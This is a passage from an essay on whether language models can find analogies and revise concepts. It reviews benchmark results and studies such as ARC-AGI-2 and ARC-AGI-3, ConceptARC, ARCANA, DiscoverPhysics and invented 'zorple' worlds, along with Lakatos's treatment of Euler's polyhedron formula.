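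ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for only a little longer. In December 2025 the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scored 37.6 per cent. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8. Those three and several other models all scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Teams in the foundation's competition, whose programs must run offline, made similar progress. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year and that four teams passed 85 per cent.

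Targeted training accounts for part of this. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (*PotARCin*, 2026) cite reports that OpenAI and Anthropic trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. They think other developers probably did the same. The hidden tasks have different rules, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But training on hundreds of ARC tasks prepares a model for the kinds of rules they use, an advantage that a person seeing one for the first time lacks.

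*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compares the results of training the same network separately on two sets of computer-generated examples. With examples derived from ARC-AGI-1, the network solved 23.9 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at the first attempt. With examples derived from ARC-AGI-2's own training tasks, it solved 30.7 per cent. When allowed a thousand attempts, it solved about 46 per cent either way. Practice on more similar tasks therefore seems to have helped the network choose the right answer first, but to have done little to increase the number of tasks it could solve with many attempts. The leading models are far stronger than this network and may respond differently to such practice.

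Good engineering accounts for another part. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of a language model each write and test a program that might transform the grids. The system then checks their solutions and revises the candidate answers. For one of his two final entries, Frieder also trained the model by reinforcement on records of its own work, but he attributes the result to many choices rather than any single one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous competition, had already identified such cycles of feedback and revision as the main theme of that year's progress.

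This method works because every ARC task comes with a way to reject bad guesses. A program that fails on the example grids must be wrong, and a computer can find this out in an instant. The pupil with the batteries has no worked examples to check her comparison against. She could test her prediction by building the circuit, but for many of the analogies that matter in science, the test may take years. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 show that models can find an unfamiliar rule when they have good feedback, and say less about how well they judge an analogy without it. (ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to discover the rules of a game by playing it, makes feedback harder to get.)

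### The right grid and the intended rule

A model can also produce the right grid using a rule that nobody intended. To investigate this, Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell designed an easier set of puzzles, described in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The set covers 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten tasks for each concept and three test grids per task. People did far better than any program the researchers tested at the time.

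By 2025, o3 had caught up with people. When Beger and colleagues gave it the grids as tables of numbers, it got 77 per cent of them right at medium reasoning effort, against 73 per cent for people. The team also asked three models to state their rules, and compared these with the rules that people had written in the original study. In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest colours and choosing the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it did not depend on the colour's position in the row.

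When o3 could run code, about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 per cent for people. The gap between models and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. People also saw pictures, while the models saw each colour as a number, which makes it easy to form rules about numerical order. Nobody has checked whether people would use the same shortcuts if they worked from the numbers.

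With pictures, by contrast, the models' grids understated how well they understood the tasks. When o3 could run code, it produced 29 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 6 per cent correctly and stated the rule for 24 per cent. The models often worked out what to do but failed to produce the correct grid.

These models are now old. For *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. As well as completing the usual grid, each model had to use the rule in five other ways:

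- write a program that carries it out;
- say which of five pairs of grids obey it;
- make up a new pair;
- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Models from the three best-known companies completed 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary grids, but the five models tested passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores on the grids, but Gemini passed all five further tests on 58 per cent of tasks and Claude on 38 per cent.

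Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 85 per cent chance on each would pass them all only 44 per cent of the time. But the scores fell much further, to between 1 and 8 per cent, on 50 new tasks the team made by hand. The team gives no comparable figure for people. Two or three colleagues tried each new task, and the team kept it if at least one produced the right grid, but nobody reports how people would do on the other five tests.

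The team also found that models often contradicted their own programs. A model might write a correct program for a rule and then accept a pair of grids that the program would reject. This looks like the potemkins of Mancoridis and colleagues, but each test took place in a new conversation, where the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again. Some of the contradictions may therefore have occurred because the model found the rule in one conversation and missed it in another, rather than because it had the rule and could not use it.

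*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models apply a single rule. The team released 1,600 new tasks in November 2026 on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They did not ask models to state their rules, but a model that has the intended rule should be able to apply it to all ten grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight openly available reasoning models tested, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of tasks, but all ten in only 23 per cent. It did best on finding the centre of something (83 per cent) and worst on counting (33 per cent).

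Two reviewers checked that the examples in each task determined the rule, but the study has no human scores. The team also trained a tiny network from scratch on the examples alone. With three examples per task, it solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of tasks, but with 24 it did so in 58 per cent, well ahead of every reasoning model. That result fits Benson-Tilsen's complaint that training can give a system a concept, but only with a lot of data. The team chose to test only models whose weights are public, so the most capable models might do much better from three examples.

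### Melting ice and pulleys

In ARC the source and the target are both coloured grids, so most of its analogies are near ones. Chen, Wang and Wang designed ARCANA (October 2026) to test far analogies. Each of its 200 tasks hides something from everyday life or physics in the grids, such as rings on a column, a cat, or candles burning down on a cake. In one task, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. Ice melts only where hot water touches it, and the total number of cells stays the same, so six cells of ice and four of hot water would become ten of cold water. A solver who recognises melting can guess most of these rules at once, but must ignore the fact that real ice shrinks as it melts.

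Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers. At least six people were assigned to each task, and each person had one attempt at it. They got 58 per cent exactly right, or 69 per cent when the researchers allowed small errors such as a stray cell. For 93.5 per cent of the tasks, at least two people gave an exactly correct answer. The researchers gave each model twelve attempts at a task, using different prompts with or without pictures, and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

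| Solver | Exactly right | Allowing small slips |
|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | 9% |

The models trailed despite their extra attempts, so the gap was wider than the table suggests. But all four models date from late 2025 and ran at their default reasoning settings. Those settings may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 came last, although it was the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 with a large reasoning budget. The leading scores on ARC-AGI-2 have more than doubled since then, so the gap on ARCANA may have closed. A single author graded every answer, so nobody knows how often a second grader would have agreed.

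The researchers asked people and models what the grids represented, which is more useful than the scores alone. Among people, correct analogies tended to accompany correct answers, with a correlation of 0.39. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro recognised a pulley every time and solved 67 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never recognised one and solved none. This is some evidence that recognising the analogy helps solvers find the answer, though it isn't always necessary. One task encodes Kepler's law that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but a solver can treat it as an ordinary ARC puzzle by noticing that the number of purple cells never changes.

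### Relations inside the model

A model might represent a relation internally and still fail to use it in its answer. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested for this in three small open models from 2023 and 2024, using analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the correct completion is "George Orwell". They kept only the analogies whose facts the model knew when asked directly, and dropped those it could complete without the first pair. They then used a technique that turns a model's internal activity into words to check whether that activity contained the relation "author of".

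The relation was present much less often when the model answered wrongly. When the researchers supplied it by replacing the first pair in a failed analogy with one from a successful analogy, the answer changed in at most 38 per cent of cases. In up to 38 per cent of the remaining cases, they could correct the answer by copying internal activity from one position in the sentence to another. So in some failures the model had the relation but did not apply it. By contrast, earlier research found that people have most trouble spotting the relation and then apply it fairly easily.

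McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, report a larger gap between models' answers and their internal activity, but the evidence for it is weaker. Llama 3 models had to rank passages from Augustine's sermons by how closely they paralleled a given one. In these sermons, phrases such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded" echo each other. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored below 0.2 when asked, while a simple program trained to read their internal activity scored 0.93. But Augustine put parallel phrases close together, and ranking passages only by their distance in the text from the given one scored 0.98, so the program may have learned little more than position.

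On a second task, matching stories that illustrate the same proverb, reading the small models' internal activity and asking them directly both scored about 0.35. Two larger models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 0.82 on the stories and 0.9 on the sermons when asked directly. The study has no human scores for either task.

Mondorf and colleagues found better evidence of abstraction in Qwen3.5-27B. They recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the examples for each task. In 73 per cent of comparisons, the activity was more similar for two tasks that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two that required different operations. Chance would give 50 per cent. The figure was still 72 per cent when the team compared only tasks that looked alike, but it was lower, at 65 per cent, for broader concepts such as "inside and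 outside". The model therefore groups puzzles partly by the operation they require, which is the kind of similarity that structure-mapping requires. The team did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed, so the grouping might play no part in how the model solves the puzzles.

### Completing an analogy and finding one

In letter-string and ARC tasks, the solver sees examples and must work out the next case. The solver has to find the rule, but knows that one exists, that it covers the new case, and that nothing else matters. Benson-Tilsen asks for a model that finds the analogy on its own, in an unfamiliar domain. High scores on letter-string and ARC tasks are weak evidence that a model can do this. They do remove one reason for doubt, since a model that could not transfer a simple rule to new symbols would be unlikely to transfer a whole theory.

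ARCANA comes closer, because nobody tells the solver to think of ice. But its designers started from melting and built a grid to match, so there is always a good analogy to find. The solver also has no use for the analogy after completing the grid, whereas the pupil with the batteries can keep using one to ask about switches, longer wires or a second bulb.

In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models sentences and short stories, asked for analogies in other domains of the models' choosing, and collected ten answers to each. Even when the prompt called for creative and diverse answers, the ten answers fell into only about two groups of similar subjects on average. The most varied model, Grok-4.5, averaged 3.5. Given a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", models kept returning to books and quiet rivers. The researchers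 tried several ways to make the answers more varied, but the gains were small and the analogies often got worse.

This shows a narrow range, and a model that draws only on books and rivers will miss many useful sources. But the study doesn't measure how much can be inferred from each analogy. Maxwell, the researchers' example, needed only a few comparisons with fluids and machinery to develop his theory of electromagnetism. A model could produce analogies in ten domains without any of them leading to a prediction. The study also doesn't show how varied people's analogies would be.

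People are much worse at finding analogies than at using them. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had just read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along different roads. Only about three in ten of these students found the answer unprompted, but about three-quarters did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. A tester could run the same comparison on models, with new stories in place of the famous fortress. The difference between scores with and without the hint would show how much a model's success depends on being told that the story is relevant.

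## Whether models can revise a concept when new facts constrain it

Benson-Tilsen also asks for a model that changes an idea when new facts do not fit it, which using an analogy does not require. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how people revise ideas in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), an imagined classroom argument about solids with flat faces. The class starts from Leonhard Euler's formula *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

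Then the pupils think of solids that do not fit. A square picture frame, with joints running diagonally across its corners, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A cube with a smaller cubic cavity inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. (The cavity is less far-fetched than it sounds. Johann Hessel, a mineralogist, wrote about such solids in 1832 after seeing cubes of lead sulphide inside translucent crystals.)

One response is to rule out the counterexamples by declaring that a picture frame was never a polyhedron, the kind of solid the formula describes. This preserves the formula, but the pupil learns nothing about frames and will have to rule out the next counterexample the same way. A more careful pupil restricts the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. Her claim is now true but narrower than it needs to be, because an L-shaped block is not convex and still satisfies the formula (12 − 18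 + 8 = 2).

To revise the idea, a pupil has to ask where the proof goes wrong. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. Diagonals then divide the flat network into triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so *V* − *E* + *F* stays the same. It also stays the same as triangles are removed from the outside in a suitable order, until only one is left and the value is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face gives 2.

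The frame will not lie flat after losing a face, however far it stretches, because its surface runs around a tunnel. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, and removing a face from one leaves the other closed. So the pupil should count surfaces and tunnels. If *S* is the number of separate surfaces and *T* the number of tunnels through them, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2*S* − 2*T*. This gives 2 for the cube, 0 for the frame and 4 for the hollow cube. It also explains why Euler's formula worked for so long, since people had mostly been looking at solids with one surface and no tunnels.

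### Turning the solids into a test

A tester could give a model the definition of a polyhedron, Euler's formula, Cauchy's proof and a few solids that obey the formula, then show it the picture frame and ask what should change. The tester should follow up with solids the model has not seen, because what the model can do next matters more than how it words its reply. For a frame with two openings, V − E + F is −2. For a block with a cavity shaped like a picture frame, it is 24 − 44 + 22 = 2, the same as for a plain cube, because the cavity's surface adds 2 and the tunnel in that surface subtracts 2.

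An answer is a patch if it handles the frame but predicts nothing about these other solids. "The formula holds except for picture frames" is a patch. So is a list that assigns 0 to tunnels and 4 to cavities, since it gives no value for a solid with both. A revision still works where the old version did, predicts the new cases and explains why the old version failed where it did. Excluding a case can also be a revision. Mathematicians exclude 1 from the prime numbers because otherwise 6 could be 2 × 3 or 1 × 2 × 3, and no number would have a unique set of prime factors.

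The formula with surfaces and tunnels has been in textbooks for a long time, so a model may recite it on seeing the frame. One way to detect this is to ask about a large cube with a small cube glued to the middle of one face. This solid has one surface and no tunnels, so the textbook formula predicts 2, but the count is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The face under the small cube has become a ring, and Cauchy's method of cutting faces into triangles with diagonals does not work on a ring without changes. Erasing the diagonal joints of the picture frame makes a harder test. Its front and back become rings, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so a solver who checks only the total will think Euler's formula holds.

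A model that recited the formula and then went wrong on the glued cubes would be a potemkin in Mancoridis and colleagues' sense. But designers of computer-aided design software use a published formula that accounts for ring-shaped faces, so a model could pass this version from memory too. To be confident that a model has revised an idea for itself, a tester needs a subject nobody has written about.

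### Beliefs, rules and concepts

People use "revising" to mean changing a belief, a rule or a concept. A pupil who thought the picture frame obeyed Euler's formula, then counted its corners and edges and found that it didn't, has changed a belief. If she writes a different equation in the same *V*, *E* and *F*, she has changed a rule. She changes a concept when those quantities are not enough, and she has to count something new or alter what she means by a polyhedron. As a rough check, she has changed a concept if she could not have stated her new view in the terms she started with. The check is rough because a pupil who already counted tunnels for some other purpose would need only a new rule.

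Changing a belief is the easiest of these to study, because probability theory specifies how much the belief should change. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and then sees evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, it should raise that probability to 75 per cent. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, measured how closely models from five families followed this rule, using models trained only to predict text. According to *ai safety camp 10 outputs*, a 2025 summary of that year's projects, larger and more capable models followed it more closely.

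Results on scientific tasks are less encouraging. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of the reasoning that models wrote down while working in eight scientific fields. The models ignored evidence in 68 per cent of these records and revised a belief because something had refuted it in only 26 per cent, even when they reached correct answers. A model whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, so the 26 per cent is not a success rate, but ignoring evidence is harder to excuse.

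Other researchers test whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules given in the prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a dictionary and some translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit in such tests came from the grammar book's translated examples rather than its explanations. So success at the task did not show that models could learn a rule from a description of it.

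*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses invented languages instead. One prompt asks for a twenty-sentence story in a language identical to English except that new words replace all the main verbs. The model has to use the new verbs consistently and leave the rest of the grammar unchanged, which takes some control. But it can keep its existing concepts of running or eating and just relabel them, much as in the experiment where models learned that a place with a made-up name was Paris.

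### A science of zorples

The pseudonymous writer Egg Syntax wanted a subject that could not be in any model's training data. Egg Syntax's 2024 post, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, asked whether language models could reason carefully, step by step, in situations new to them. If they could not, and larger models would not fix it, AGI would need at least one more breakthrough.

*Numberwang*, a small pilot published in January 2025, adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The model receives three lists of whole numbers that obey a hidden rule. In each round, it proposes hypotheses and submits five new lists, then is told which of the five obey the rule. It must give a final answer after at most 19 rounds.

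A solver looking for the rule behind the lists 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18; 7, 7, 14, 21; and 4, 4, 8 might guess that every number must be a multiple of the first. She tries 4, 12, but it breaks the rule. She can save her guess by adding that the second number must equal the first, but then 4, 4, 12 fails too, and she needs another condition. She will do better to give up on multiples and look at how each number follows from those before it. The actual rule is that each number after the first either repeats the previous one or is the sum of the previous two.

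Eleven models from late 2024 each tried to work out ten rules. Four models found none, five found one, o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. On average, the models found 11 per cent of the rules. They often looked for lists that would confirm their guess, although their instructions were to try to refute it. When evidence contradicted their guess, some added special cases to it, as the solver above is tempted to do. The post calls these special cases "epicycles", after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to correct their account of the planets.

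The score understates those models' ability, because in about a quarter of cases they failed to produce output the experimenters' program could read. People are not very good at this either. Only about a fifth of Wason's subjects solved his one problem, the easiest of the ten here, though he had deliberately misled them with his example. In the pilot, the experimenters also tried four rules on each other and found each one in two to eleven turns.

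For the full experiment, a program generated small worlds at random, including the names of everything in them. A world might contain eight objects called zorples. Each has a number called its zibblosity, and may or may not be quizzleplistic. The model can "splorficate" a zorple or "wuzzle" it, and an automated assistant reports what happens. The model has to choose its own experiments to find out what these actions do. Splorficating might double a zorple's zibblosity, for example. The plan was then to check the model's understanding in ways such as having it predict the results of new experiments.

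A team ran the experiment at AI Safety Camp between January and April 2025. The summary in *ai safety camp 10 outputs* reports that leading models could do the task, "although not yet reliably". It gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the models succeeded usually or only sometimes. Egg Syntax nevertheless considered the question settled. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of the project, argues that models will probably become reliable at what they now do unreliably. It gives language models an 80 per cent chance of reaching AGI, which it defines as doing most cognitive tasks as well as most people, if progress continues as expected.

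The experiment seems to answer the charge that models can only repeat what they have read, since nobody had written about zorples. It is much weaker evidence that models can revise concepts, because the program gives the model a list of the kinds of object, their properties and the available operations, and everything in the world happens in those terms. The model can discover a rule, such as that splorficating doubles zibblosity, but it never learns that "zibblosity" was a bad concept and that it should have been measuring something else.

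### Physics with different laws

Physics allows richer test worlds, but models have already read about it. *NewtonBench* (2025) contains 324 tasks that alter familiar laws. For instance, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, so that doubling the distance divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4. A model that recites Newton's law will be wrong. According to Wiemann and colleagues, leading models found about 30 per cent of the laws in the complex tasks, and very slight measurement noise halved their performance. The model can still assume that the law is a formula in mass and distance, so this too is a test of rule revision.

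Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, start from 118 problems in current research. One concerns how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. For each problem, they add structure to a published formula, such as a term for the energy that the rock absorbs along the way, and put the new formula into a simulator with realistic noise. The language model chooses what to measure, within a budget, and submits its proposed law.

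The scoring gives more credit to models that get past what they already knew: 50 per cent for finding only the published formula, 75 for finding most of the added terms and 100 for the whole structure. GPT-6 averaged 72 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 59 and GPT-5.5 58. Ten of the other eleven models scored between 42 and 53, and GPT-4o-mini scored 33. Most models apparently did little better overall than if they had found only the published formula each time, though a model could also average 50 by finding everything in some worlds and nothing in others.

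The models had not simply memorised the old laws, either. When Huang and colleagues gave them the names of the quantities but no data, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, reproducing 44 per cent of the published formulas. For 46 of the 118 problems, no model could reproduce the formula.

In a companion set of tasks, the models had to improve on published formulas using real data, and Huang and colleagues checked whether the proposals made scientific sense. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a peak that does not exist. Weaker models often found laws as good as those of the leading models while they worked, but submitted worse ones. Like the reader of Benson-Tilsen's printout of definitions, these models may need better judgement about their own ideas more than they need additional ideas.

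*DiscoverPhysics* comes closer to testing concept revision. Its 22 simulated worlds include features such as forces that sometimes reverse direction, particles the model cannot see, and extra dimensions. The model places test particles, watches them move, and can use a program to fit the numbers in a law it proposes. It then submits a law and a written explanation. The model passes only if its law predicts new paths with an error below 10 per cent of their variance and another language model gives its explanation at least 90 per cent of the marks on a scheme written by experts.

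Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models in the spring of 2026. The strongest model passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed on those with hidden structure. The model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising the underlying explanation.

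Hidden structure would be hard for models to handle. Suppose two particles look close together but lie far apart in a direction the model cannot observe. They will barely attract each other, while another pair at the same apparent distance attracts strongly, so no force law that depends only on apparent distance can be right for both. A model can keep adding terms to the law, or it can revise what it means by "distance", which would be a real change of concept.

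The failures in this study are more informative than successes would have been. Physicists have written a great deal about extra dimensions and invisible matter, so a model could have passed by picking the right idea from those it already knew, and the models that failed did not manage even that. The models in the study are older than GPT-6, though, and GPT-6 did better than GPT-5.5 on Huang and colleagues' altered laws, which suggests that newer models would do better here too.

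### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, gives the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no instructions, list of objects or stated goal. Earlier versions included worked examples of a rule, whereas here the player has to try things, work out what the coloured patches represent and how they behave, guess what counts as winning, and then win. Later levels of a game often require something that the first level did not. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into deciding what the objects and their properties are, and finding out how actions change them, which is the only part that the experiment with zorples tested.

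The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline used to be the second-best player's result, which rewarded lucky runs. At least two people without special training solved each game, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 per cent, because the baseline leaves out everybody who got stuck.

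Models at first scored very low on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and the accompanying reasoning, and is the most detailed account of how models fail to revise their concepts. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this mistake. The next level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus built on its mistake, theorised that clicking on a target would fill it, and never recovered.

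ARC Prize concluded that Opus settled confidently on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirroring but then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

These failures disappeared within months, partly because models could retain more of their earlier work. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier work. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could also keep its reasoning from one move to the next, with a way of condensing it when it grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level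 of that game with the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures are from Faisal. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won, but says this was wrong for leading models.

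Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out the gap between the model's standard score and its score with memory features. The title goes too far, because the memory features contain no information about the games and only let the model continue its reasoning from where it left off. People taking the test could also remember their reasoning between moves. The standard score measures how well a model can decide what to write down for a version of itself that will remember nothing else.

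Zeng and colleagues' system gives the model more help than this. It makes the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. Using Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Fable 5 for the games where Opus did badly, the system scored 99 per cent on the public games in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the same games with the system and 13 per cent without it. These models could evidently revise a theory when they were made to compare it with the record, and part of their problem had been that they did not routinely do so. Frieder's entry for the 2026 competition encourages a similar habit. His agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, so that they do not return to a rejected hypothesis when their working memory fills up. The entry used an openly available model and scored 75.6 per cent on the public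 leaderboard.

Winning at ARC-AGI-3 probably involves some concept revision, since the player has to decide for itself what the objects are, but how much is hard to say. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra describes the compact notation it invented for tracking the games and the tools it built when it could run code. In a maze game, it wrote a program for finding its way, added another when it met guards to fight, and added a third when the guards began to patrol. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. This is impressive, but each program adds to the last. The account does not report how often Astra began with the wrong idea of what an object was and gave it up, a count that the earlier study of Opus and GPT-5.5 would make possible.

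ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and that people can work them out from basic ideas about objects and movement. It does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. Its next test, due in early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

### Heat and temperature

None of these studies tests concept revision in the strict sense. Such a test would require a model to start with a definite idea, encounter facts that cannot fit it, and change the idea itself rather than a belief or formula that uses it. *DiscoverPhysics* includes worlds where revising a concept would help, but its scoring does not distinguish a model that changed its idea of distance from one that recalled a theory with extra dimensions. In ARC-AGI-3, the model starts with no particular idea that a tester could watch it revise.

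*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) describes a procedure that isolates the moment when a concept needs revising. A simple program learns the meanings of invented words by eliminating hypotheses from a fixed list. For some words, the observations eventually eliminate every hypothesis, as the picture frame eliminates every version of "*V* − *E* + *F* is always the same". A language model then receives the observations and proposes up to five new kinds of rule. The program discards any that conflict with past observations and tests the rest on four new ones before accepting them, so that fitting the old data is not enough. But the researchers decided beforehand what forms a proposal could take, such as two simpler rules joined by "or", so they did much of the work of widening the range of hypotheses themselves.

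The history of science suggests a better test. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, people often used one idea of heat for both how hot a thing is and how much heat it contains. Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. No formula for "hotness" can account for this while the word covers both quantities. Black's work helped separate them into what we now call heat and temperature.

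A tester could invent worlds of zorples to check whether a model revises a concept when it needs to. The model would learn a property called zibblosity, use it successfully for a while, and then encounter objects whose behaviour depends on two quantities that zibblosity had treated as one. A model that revised the concept would replace zibblosity with two properties, reinterpret the earlier experiments and predict the results of new ones, rather than just add a special rule for those objects. In half of the worlds, adding one term to a formula should be enough, so that a model can't pass by splitting every concept. People should take the test too, because scientists took a long time to separate heat from temperature, and nobody knows how many educated adults could make a similar distinction about zorples in an afternoon.

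## Whether models form new concepts in mathematics and science

Testers invent fictional worlds, such as worlds of zorples, because they need problems whose answers no model can have read. Unsolved problems in mathematics also meet this need, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. But a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts. Benson-Tilsen expected AI to do impressive algebraic work, which manipulates such concepts, so an AI proof of a famous theorem counts against his view only if the proof needed a new one.

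### Better choices and new moves

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. (2026) treats problem-solving as a search through possible moves and calls anything that reshapes the search a concept. If a proof has ten steps and each step offers a hundred choices, there are 100¹⁰ possible paths, far too many to try.

An implicit concept helps a person choose among the moves they already have. A chess player who senses danger in a position looks at some moves first and ignores others, but the legal moves stay the same. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, relied on concepts of this kind.

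An explicit concept lets a mathematician take steps she could not take before. The people of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could walk through the city and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Someone who tries a route and fails learns only that this route fails. Euler instead counted the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who arrives somewhere has to leave again, so every piece of land needs an even number of bridges, except perhaps the ones where the walk starts and ends. Königsberg's four pieces of land had five, three, three and three bridges, so no such walk was possible. Counting bridges replaces the search for routes with a different kind of reasoning, as colouring the board with two missing corners does for the search for domino placements.

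Asvin G. thinks a good concept does more than solve the problem it came from. It should help with a family of problems, raise questions nobody could ask before, and connect fields that looked separate. Euler's problem about bridges led to the general idea of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and then to questions about colouring the points and about how many lines a graph can have. People can also share explicit concepts and combine them. Mendeleev combined atomic weight with chemical similarity to make the periodic table, and used a gap in it to predict the properties of gallium, which chemists discovered in 1875. This example supports the commenters who told Benson-Tilsen that creativity is mostly a matter of combining concepts, because Mendeleev already had both ingredients.

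According to Asvin G., language models keep the same concepts throughout a single episode of reasoning and cannot take Euler's step. Demski's reply to Benson-Tilsen also applies here, since a model can write down a definition as it reasons and use it a page later.

In formal mathematics, an explicit concept doesn't make anything newly provable, because you can always replace a defined term with its definition. It only makes the proof shorter, though the difference in length can be enormous. If each of thirty definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes more than 500 million copies of the first. New definitions in an AI system's proof therefore aren't enough to show that it formed an important new concept, since any long proof contains plenty. At least one of them has to provide a new way to approach the problem, as counting bridges did for Euler.

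### Points a unit apart

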